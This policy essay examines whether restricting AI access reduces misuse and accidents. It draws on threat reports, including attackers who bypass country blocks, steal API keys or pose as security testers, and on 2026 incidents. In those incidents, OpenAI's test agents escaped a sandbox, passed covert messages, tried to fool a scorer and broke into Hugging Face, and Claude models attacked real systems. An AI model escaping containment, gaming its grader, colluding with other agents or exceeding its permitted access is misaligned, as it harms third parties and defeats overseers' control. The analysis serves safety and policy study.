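Before OpenAI released the weights of its two gpt-oss language models, it tried to estimate how much they could help someone who intends harm. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. After this training, the model almost never refused harmful requests.

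In biology, the altered model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. On four outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The extra training made little difference to its hacking ability. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges.

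OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in that conclusion. But it did not give the rival open models the same dangerous training, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

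OpenAI judged gpt-oss acceptable to release because the model was not capable enough to be very dangerous and because similar models were already public. The result does not show that OpenAI had made open weights safe, and a stronger model could fail the same test. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small improvements could eventually produce a dangerous open model, even if no single release seemed to matter. They also expect that even small open models may reach the High level if progress continues.

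Another approach is to stop a model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used an automatic filter to remove texts related to biological threats from training data. The strictest version of the filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), which is small compared with leading models.

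The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats but about as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text that O'Brien and colleagues had removed. Earlier protections usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

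But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them, for example through a search tool. A second technique, which disrupts how a model processes such text, largely prevented this. None of the defences stopped an attack that both trained the model further and supplied it with the information.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model with a search tool may add little in such cases, because a person could run the same search. This is less reassuring for stronger models, which may still help someone find dangerous facts and combine them, even if the models never learned those facts in training. The experts who tested Mythos Preview particularly valued being able to do weeks of reading across several fields in a single session.

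Light filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data, yet the model's biology scores were about what its general ability would predict. *Deep Ignorance* shows that, in small models, thorough filtering works better, but it measured success with factual questions. A much larger model might work out the missing facts from the biology left in its training data. The UK AI Security Institute, some of whose researchers worked on *Deep Ignorance*, says it remains unclear how effective filtering can be in practice.

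Filtering also looks less promising against hacking. Most of gpt-oss's failures on those tests came from general weaknesses, such as using time poorly or stopping too soon, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge. A model that gets better at ordinary programming is likely to overcome these weaknesses without training on anything about attacks.

Even when filtering works, someone may still have to decide who gets access, because vaccine researchers need some of the knowledge that a filter removes. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting a filtered model could give trusted users a separate database of the missing material. The company would then need to vet only the people who asked for the database.

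### Intentions, later steps and rare attackers

Uplift trials measure ability among people who mean no harm, so they cannot show how many people would attempt an attack, or whether a capable AI assistant would make someone more likely to try. A terrorist might also work harder than a paid participant, or give up sooner for fear of arrest. Records of real attacks are better evidence on these points.

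The tasks also cover only part of what an attack requires. Active Site's participants tried to make a small amount of a harmless virus in a laboratory that was already supplied. An attacker would have to obtain a laboratory and supplies without attracting attention, make something dangerous without being infected, and release it effectively. AI might help with some of these steps and not others, so a 1.4-fold gain on laboratory tasks does not mean a 1.4-fold increase in attacks. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says it is not yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effects in the real world.

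Trials are especially poor at detecting an effect on a few exceptional people. Suppose AI would enable one novice in 1,000 to make a dangerous virus and do nothing for the rest. A trial with 77 people in its AI group would have only about a 7% chance of including anyone it helped, and even then the group's average would barely change. But in a country with millions of science graduates, AI would give thousands of people the ability to make such a virus.

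Another reason highly skilled attackers are difficult to study is that world-class virologists are few, have very different skills, and have little time for an eight-week trial. GovAI recommends starting to develop expert trials now because they will be much harder to design and run than novice trials.

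## Records of who has misused AI and how they got access

Real cases can show what uplift trials leave out, such as who tries to do harm with AI, how they get access and what they achieve. Most evidence about these cases comes from AI companies, which investigate suspicious accounts, ban them and describe some of the cases in threat reports.

### Who misused AI and how they got in

One of the most detailed records is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Its chapters on hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance and weapons describe 31 cases. About half involve governments, their contractors or their arms industries. Others involve criminals, firms that sell propaganda or surveillance, political activists and people working alone.

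The table shows how some of these people got access to Claude. A VPN (virtual private network) makes a user appear to be somewhere else. An API key is a secret code that lets a customer's software use a model, and the customer pays for that use.

| Who | Purpose | Way in | Restriction beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian state propaganda offices | Planning influence campaigns | VPNs and foreign phone numbers | Country block |
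| Freelance engineers in Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Rented servers that hid their location | Country block |
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | Data theft and extortion | Own accounts and API keys stolen from victims | None reported |
| A French-speaking activist | Hacking European political parties | Stolen API keys | None reported |
| One man in Bangladesh | Mass-produced fake news | 29 accounts used in rotation | None reported |
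| A consultant in Mali | A phone surveillance system for state intelligence | One subscription | None reported |

Eighteen of the 31 cases have links to China, Russia or Iran. A rule aimed at those countries would have missed most of the other 13. One of these involved a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites and changed its politics to suit each client. Another was the Malian system, which a consultant designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant, but this did not shut the system down because it runs on models stored on its owner's computers.

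OpenAI has found a similar mix of people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network. NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports that the company also banned romance scammers and accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement. In June, according to OpenAI's *Tech and Tariffs Campaign* (2026), users who were probably in China connected through VPNs to make comments and cartoons attacking American trade policy.

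Many of these users wanted help with work they were already doing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to make its existing routines faster and less prone to error. The Google Threat Intelligence Group likewise reported that AI made attackers more productive in late 2025 at researching targets, deceiving people and writing malicious software.

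Anthropic chose the most notable cases for its set of 31, so they are not a typical sample. A broader Anthropic study covered 832 accounts that the company banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them used AI to make attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

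### A state-linked hacking campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into organisations' computers. It disclosed the case that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Qasim (2025) reports in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* that they breached a small number of these.

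Claude did 80% to 90% of the work in a cyberattack on its own, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were testing defences.

Anthropic already did not offer Claude in China, but that restriction failed to stop this group. Stricter identity checks might have helped, since proving that a security firm exists is harder than telling a chatbot that it does. But a state intelligence service can register a real company as a front. Anthropic could also have refused this kind of work to everyone, but that would have meant turning away the real security firms that the attackers were imitating.

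Even a perfect block would probably have only delayed the group. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones, so the delay might have lasted about that long. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same way of working among every class of attacker it investigated. By then, anyone could download free software, such as PentAGI, that organises AI models into a team of hackers.

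Another case in the 2026 report suggests that attackers no longer need the resources of a state. A group of Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha, targeted about 50 organisations and found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Two of them were undergraduates. They scouted foreign governments, but when they broke into networks by hand, all the victims were in China, so the block on users in China was failing to protect people there.

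### Influence campaigns from Iran and Russia

Claude is also blocked in Iran, but staff of three Iranian state propaganda bodies got around the block with VPNs and foreign phone numbers. They used Claude to write operating manuals, invent online personas, compile lists of targets and turn security service bulletins into posts in several languages. Anthropic judged that this work would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office.

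The Iranian users hid their location when they signed up, then repeatedly named their employers and job titles in conversation with the model. The provider learned more about them from monitoring than from the check at sign-up. This is an advantage of hosted models, since nobody would have seen those conversations if the same people had run an open-weight model in their own office.

In a similar case, OpenAI banned a group of accounts in August 2026, probably from Russia, that promoted a fake think tank called the International Burke Institute. *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (Paganini, 2026) describes an invented "sovereignty" index that the institute used to push pro-Russian views. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the institute claimed to be based in Israel and used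 the names of real researchers.

Keeping these people away from the best models probably would not have reduced their influence much. Writing propaganda is easier than hacking, and an older open model can do it. Most of the content Anthropic traced drew little or no genuine response. The French agency's sites, for instance, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages to almost no visible effect. Campaigns reached the most people through state broadcasters, which had audiences long before they had AI.

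### Stolen and resold access

People can also get past an identity check by using an approved customer's API key. In spring 2026, the French-speaking activist wrote a program that searched publicly available software packages for API keys that companies had left in them by mistake. The activist then ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on these keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. The campaign broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions.

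Criminals linked to ShinyHunters used one victim's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Stricter vetting of new customers would not have prevented the use of stolen keys, because the keys belonged to customers who would have passed. Developers could instead make stolen keys less useful, for example by accepting each key only from its owner's servers, or by freezing a key when its use suddenly changes.

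Thieves also sell stolen access keys and logged-in accounts to brokers, who supply resellers offering cheap access to restricted models. Buyers can be defrauded too. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold what it called discounted Claude access, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic passwords. Such frauds make illicit access less reliable but don't end the trade.

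Tighter restrictions on the most advanced models seem to have worked better. A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. It stole several companies' keys from one AI supplier but never reached the model. Only one misuse case in the 2026 report, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. These models also have extra safeguards against hacking.

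This is encouraging but limited evidence for the effectiveness condition. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only in June 2026, so the report covers at most three months of possible misuse, and the company can count only the intruders it noticed.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

In late September 2026, AI had not yet visibly increased the number of cyberattacks. Software makers had been fixing flaws at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Security companies were also tracking a rise, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

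The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* covers attacks that people launched, not break-ins by AI agents acting without instruction, which count as accidents. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct AI models through each stage of a break-in. Security testers developed these frameworks to find weaknesses in clients' systems. The NCSC attributed the attackers' low costs largely to the wide availability of these frameworks, combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal resellers of API access.

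Developers can find and close resold accounts, but nobody can recall an open model. The NCSC did not estimate how many attackers used each source. If nine in ten used open models, shutting down every reseller would affect at most a tenth of attackers, and some of them would switch to open models.

The NCSC's account also complicates the uplift condition. The agency found that attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker would not already have. But the frameworks worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC thought good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

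A Chinese security engineer published Artex, the framework that worried officials most, on the code-sharing site GitHub in the summer of 2026. It can turn any large language model into a hacking tool. The FBI warned in November that Artex let people with minimal technical skill run complex attacks on several targets at once, sometimes gaining high-level access within three hours of choosing a target. One set of attacks on South Korean financial companies exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people, according to the text of the warning in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026).

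Artex also shows how hard it is to withdraw a tool after publishing it. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that the developer removed it in October, saying that criminals had abused it, but that copies, altered versions and a paid edition continued to spread. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a search of the internet that found 8,427 Artex control panels between June and late November, 90% of them first seen after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and security testers. The removal did not stop the spread, though there might have been even more panels without it.

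On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) extended the warning to similar tools. It described AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. The notice gives no incident count, so it cannot show how fast incidents were increasing.

Companies in Japan must report leaks of personal data to a government commission, which received 303 reports of unauthorised access in September 2026 (about 10 a day) and 830 in the first 16 days of October (about 52 a day). The average for the previous fiscal year was 3.4 a day. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) notes that the figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms, so the real total could be higher.

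It is unclear how much of this rise was due to AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says only that AI is thought to have helped with many of the breaches. It also points out that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many of its customers. If each customer files a report, 830 reports could come from far fewer attacks. The timing fits the spread of Artex, but the commission's figures do not show which tools or models the attackers used.

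### Why the cases don't give rates

The difference condition is about rates of harm, but threat reports describe cases without giving the number of users in each group. A large group can supply most of the cases and still have the lower rate, as in this example with invented numbers.

| Users' location | Users | Known cases | Known cases per 100,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted countries | 10,000,000 | 200 | 2 |
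| Barred countries | 500,000 | 50 | 10 |

Users in permitted countries account for 80% of the known misuse cases, but a user in a barred country is five times as likely to be responsible for one. Someone who saw only the number of cases would wrongly conclude that users in permitted countries were more dangerous.

The rates could also be misleading if investigators search one group more thoroughly. Suppose they catch half of the misuse from barred countries, where they are looking for foreign spies, but only a tenth of the misuse from permitted countries. The true totals would be 100 cases from barred countries and 2,000 from permitted ones. Both groups would have a rate of 20 per 100,000, and the apparent difference would come entirely from how thoroughly investigators searched each group.

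Of Anthropic's 31 cases, 18 have links to China, Russia or Iran. This shows that dangerous users exist in those countries, but it is very weak evidence that users there are more dangerous on average. Users in barred countries disguise their location, so even Anthropic may not know how many users it has there. The company also has more reason to investigate a suspected government agency than an ordinary fraudster.

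The cases are hard to count. The man in Bangladesh had 29 accounts, which could count as one case or 29. The Russian drone engineers had nine accounts but used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. A simple count also gives a fake news site that nobody reads the same weight as the theft of millions of payment card records.

We can learn little from the record about how well country blocks work, because it doesn't include the people they stop. Anthropic found three Iranian propaganda bodies using Claude. The threat report would look the same whether 100 had tried to get in and 97 had given up, which would make the block very effective, or only three had tried, which would make it useless.

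Open-weight models leave an even larger gap in the records, because their developers can't see private use. Even if most misuse involved open models, reports by companies that host closed models would contain almost none of it. Anthropic has seen a few signs of such use. In one case, a Chinese defence researcher used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences, with targets in Taiwan, while also running a separate model on an internal network.

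Each company also sees only part of what its own users do. OpenAI found that attackers increasingly used several companies' models. One group, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators. Microsoft described how Russian spies had infected guests' devices through hotel Wi-Fi, and Anthropic later found that a group using this method had also used Claude. Neither company could have seen the whole operation from its own records alone.

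Threat reports are also a poor test of uplift. Anthropic tries to judge how much more harm an attacker did with AI than without it. Like most uplift trials, this comparison leaves out the other models the attacker could have used. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because describing its model as powerful may help sales and describing attacks as quickly stopped makes its safeguards look good.

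### Records that would allow comparisons

AI companies could fix part of this by publishing the number of active users alongside the number of cases for each group, such as users with and without verified identities, or users in different countries. For each case, a company could also state how the person got access, whether a restriction already applied to them and how investigators found them. Counting people or organisations as well as accounts would make figures from different companies easier to compare.

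A company could correct for uneven searching by picking accounts at random from each group and examining them all in the same way. The samples would have to be large. If one account in 5,000 were involved in serious misuse, a sample of 100,000 would contain about 20 cases, enough to detect a fivefold difference between groups but not a 20% difference. Examining so many private conversations would also intrude on many innocent people, so an automated first check might be the only acceptable method.

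Companies already share some information. OpenAI told Anthropic about people in Kenya who had returned to its service after a ban, and the tip led Anthropic to a fake grassroots political campaign. If every large developer sent such reports to an independent body, that body could count someone who misused three companies' models as one person instead of three.

For open models, the best evidence would have to come from victims. Investigators sometimes recover an attacker's tools, which may show which model directed the attack and whether the attacker ran it on their own computers or used it through a stolen account. Japan's commission already requires a report within days of a breach, and it could ask for these details in a follow-up once the company has investigated. Many answers would be "unknown", but the rest would help show whether attackers relied on open models or on resold access.

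## Accidents and safety practice compared across developers

For accidents, the difference condition holds if excluded developers would handle a powerful model more carelessly than developers with access. The best-documented accidents of 2026 happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have ample access and large safety teams.

### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI tests its models' hacking ability before releasing them. In one test, ExploitGym, AI agents must break into a program through a particular security flaw and retrieve a secret code called a flag. OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards for the test and ran it in a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. Agents could fetch software only through Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's network.

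According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began in May 2026, two months before the attack, when agents in training received tasks that depended on files they couldn't reach. Some began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to get onto the internet, and an internal team had noticed some of this activity. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory. A security alert followed the next day, and the staff on call traced it to the test and advised that the run didn't need to stop. After Artifactory crashed under the agents' traffic on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws it knew about and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

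A day later, agents were passing messages again, this time in the names of Artifactory's folders. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

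Many of these agents had tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. Within hours they worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way, so hundreds of them began looking for ways to fool it. They turned to Hugging Face to look for records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer worked. OpenAI (2026) at first described the aim as stealing the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think learning about the scorer mattered more.

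On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the message board. The next day, agents uploaded datasets designed to make Hugging Face's servers leak data, and later uploaded others designed to make the servers run the agents' commands. In under 13 hours, they went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They ran code on 41 parts of the company's production system and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in its analysis, The Decoder reported.

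About 700 agents took part. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the agents active on the board joined it. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but reasoned that it would help the other agents.

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged agents breaking into the company's own infrastructure, and investigators connected the two incidents the next day.

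The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. Rules about who may use a released model would therefore not have prevented the accident. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged this behaviour as unsafe. That is somewhat reassuring about customers' use, but not about internal tests run without those safeguards.

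Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and mainly studied the week of the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their findings, although they say they noted any important removals.

### Anthropic's break-ins

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed records of 141,006 test runs and found three cases of Claude breaking into the systems of real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In August, it found a fourth case, from January 2026, in transcripts that the review had missed. An outside firm, Irregular, had built all the exercises. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that the models therefore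 did not technically escape.

| Model | What it did | When it saw signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised a real company, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
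| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Reasoned that it was in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

In July, Anthropic described these cases as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had appeared to believe that everything was simulated. It changed its mind in September, after researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run from different points and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence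 in ways that justified continuing, and that they had been reckless in pursuing a narrow task.

The internal model may have stopped by luck, since it usually continued when researchers replayed its run. Anthropic also could not rely on the victims to detect a break-in, because neither of the first two organisations it reached had noticed one.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body dedicated to AI safety, had a separate accident with the same company's model. The institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

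### The pauses and the European response

Both companies stopped some of their work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says Anthropic paused outside parties' hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and halted the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for several weeks. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and had usually checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

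OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its next models for two weeks in August while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* adds that its largest planned training run stayed on hold.

These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the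 kill switch had also failed. The pause lasted until 1 October, when frontier training restarted without internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

The company gave up something for safety when it stopped its most valuable training for eleven days. But the pause followed an accident that the August work should have made less likely, so it is better evidence that the company is willing to react to accidents than that it can prevent them.

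In October 2026, The Next Web reported that the European Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models. Reuters, citing a 4 December Bloomberg story, said the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month. Some lawyers think a research exemption in the EU's AI Act covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could penalise a company for a careless release but not for an accident like the one at Hugging Face.

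### Why the accidents happened at safety-minded laboratories

The accidents in this record happened at the developers that talk most about safety, which could be read as evidence against the difference condition. In *Locked Down*, a summer 2026 essay, Leicht calls the pattern a temporary artefact. Almost nobody except OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had models above a certain threshold of danger. A developer whose model cannot find an unknown flaw in Artifactory will have no such escape to report, however careless it is.

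Leicht worries that governments will restrict access to AI, and he would have liked an argument for spreading it widely. But he says using the accidents as one would be dishonest, because he expects less secure developers and people with bad intentions to do much worse once they have similar models.

OpenAI's experience supports the first part of his argument. When a sandbox blocked its earlier models, they stopped and returned to the user. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that a new long-running model often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox. The developer was the same, but the more persistent model exposed weaknesses that earlier models had not.

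In this example with invented numbers, a careful developer and a careless one test their models in sandboxes. The careless developer starts with a weak model and later gets a strong one.

| Developer | Model | Test runs | Escapes | Escapes per 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Strong | 1,000,000 | 20 | 2 |
| Careless | Weak | 200,000 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Careless | Strong | 200,000 | 20 | 10 |

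The careless developer's rate of escapes is a quarter of the careful developer's while it has only the weak model, but five times the careful developer's when both have equally strong models. A restriction that kept the careless developer from getting the strong model would therefore prevent accidents, even though that developer would have looked safer on its record up to then.

This argument shows that the raw record cannot refute the difference condition, but it doesn't show that the condition is true. Leicht's expectation that others will do worse is a forecast, and it will get easier to check. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into real systems in January 2026. The best open developers would have had a comparable model by about September, based on the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of how far open models lag behind. If they reported no accidents after that, weak models would no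 longer be enough to explain the lack of reports.

An Anthropic experiment gives better evidence that a developer's care matters at a given level of capability. Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks from its real training that could be solved only by cheating or that rewarded fooling the grader. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

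A developer that never checked its training tasks could therefore end up with a more dangerous model than an equally skilled rival that did. Flawed tasks are common. When Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems. But the experiment cannot show which developers skip these checks, and Anthropic concedes that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

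### Grades for policies and tests of models

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade companies. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic came first with 2.67 (a C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.31 and Google DeepMind with 2.08. xAI (1.17), the Chinese developer Z.ai (1.12), Meta (1.10), DeepSeek (1.02) and Alibaba Cloud (0.98) scored much lower.

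The five American companies averaged 1.87 and the three Chinese companies 1.04. This fits the difference condition if companies are divided by nationality, as they largely are under American chip controls. But the gap between Anthropic and Meta was almost twice the gap between the two national averages, and Z.ai scored slightly above Meta. A rule that admitted companies by their grades would have excluded Meta and xAI along with the Chinese developers.

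Most of these scores measure what companies publish: safety frameworks, whistleblowing policies, test results and answers to a questionnaire. The index's section on current harms also uses tests of how models behave. In the July 2025 edition, the institute cautioned that voluntary disclosure is less customary among Chinese companies, which rely less on self-governance because the state already regulates AI. A low score could therefore mean that a company takes few precautions or that it describes few of them in public. OpenAI, whose staff let the June test continue, had the second-highest score.

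The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on.

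The differences in behaviour are large, but the first result concerns misuse. The second is closer to an accident, because the user of a hijacked agent means no harm. Neither measures whether a model would break out of a sandbox or how fast its developer would notice. CAISI is not a neutral judge, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls on China. The models were also more than a year old by the end of 2026.

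Chinese organisations have done comparable work. In July 2025, Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety group, and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published a risk management framework. It sets "red lines" that no model should cross and lower "yellow lines" that serve as warnings. The laboratory tested recent Chinese and American models that month. None crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion. The tests mainly measure what models can do, so they show how much care a developer needs to take but not how careful it is.

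Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024. These are published promises, like the American companies' frameworks, and both are equally weak evidence of what happens inside a company during a test.

### Chinese and American caution

People who think China is the less cautious country can point to the index, CAISI's results, and leading Chinese developers' habit of publishing weights, which nobody can recall after an accident. Companies that are behind may also neglect safety to catch up, as some of the racing models predict. An authoritarian system may also discourage people from reporting problems. An employee who warned the public could go to prison, and an official posted to an AI company might ignore a warning sign for fear of being called a troublemaker, much as Soviet officials concealed problems before and after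 the Chernobyl disaster.

The opposite argument is that the Communist Party is determined to stay in power and tolerates no rival, so it has a strong motive to prevent an AI system from escaping human control. Such a system would threaten the party as much as anyone else. The government already supervises its technology companies closely. It has also accepted slower AI progress for other purposes, for example by discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips after the United States allowed their sale and by publicising court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI.

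However, the first decision protects Chinese chipmakers and the second protects jobs. Neither was about accidents, so they show that the government is willing to slow AI down for some national goals, but not that it would do so because of a failed safety test.

The type of supervision matters too. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public and exempt internal research. A censor who checks a chatbot's public answers would not learn that a laboratory prototype was attacking another company's servers. Close political control would reduce this danger only if officials could see internal tests, understood them and dared to report what they found.

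The American government has not shown much more caution. OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026 by their own choice, and each decided when to resume. Earlier that year, Anthropic had also dropped a pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures. The United States does have the advantage of a free press and independent researchers. OpenAI, for example, let outsiders study its worst accident and publish their findings, but it did so voluntarily and set the terms.

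Opinion in the United States is divided even about Anthropic, the company with the highest safety grade. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the abandoned pledge. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. They included the AI pioneer Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute.

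Tegmark's signature is consistent with his institute's index, because a C+ can be the highest grade among the developers and still be too low for the task. Anthropic says that one company cannot solve this problem alone. In August, it called for the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way of slowing down together "as soon as possible". This answers the charge of racing only if Anthropic would move more slowly under such an agreement and cannot reasonably do so without one.

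For access restrictions, how much safety practice varies among developers within each country matters more than the country's average. If the most careless American developer is about as careless as a typical Chinese one, a rule based on nationality still admits a developer of the kind it aims to exclude. It may also exclude a careful Chinese company.

### Comparing accident rates fairly

A fair comparison would count accidents at developers with equally capable models and the same duty to report. The count depends heavily on what is treated as one accident. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in its own tests, and the OpenAI attack on Hugging Face could count as one. But Anthropic's incidents involved seven runs, each with a single Claude model working alone, while about 700 agents took part in the OpenAI attack.

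The choice of denominator matters even more, because a company could look thousands of times safer than a rival by dividing by a different total. In its first review, Anthropic found six runs with break-ins among 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which included a great deal of ordinary work, found only seven such runs, or about one in 69 million.

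There is also no agreed threshold for what counts as an incident. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Most may be trivial, and a developer that logs every attempt to probe a sandbox will appear worse than one that records only successful break-ins.

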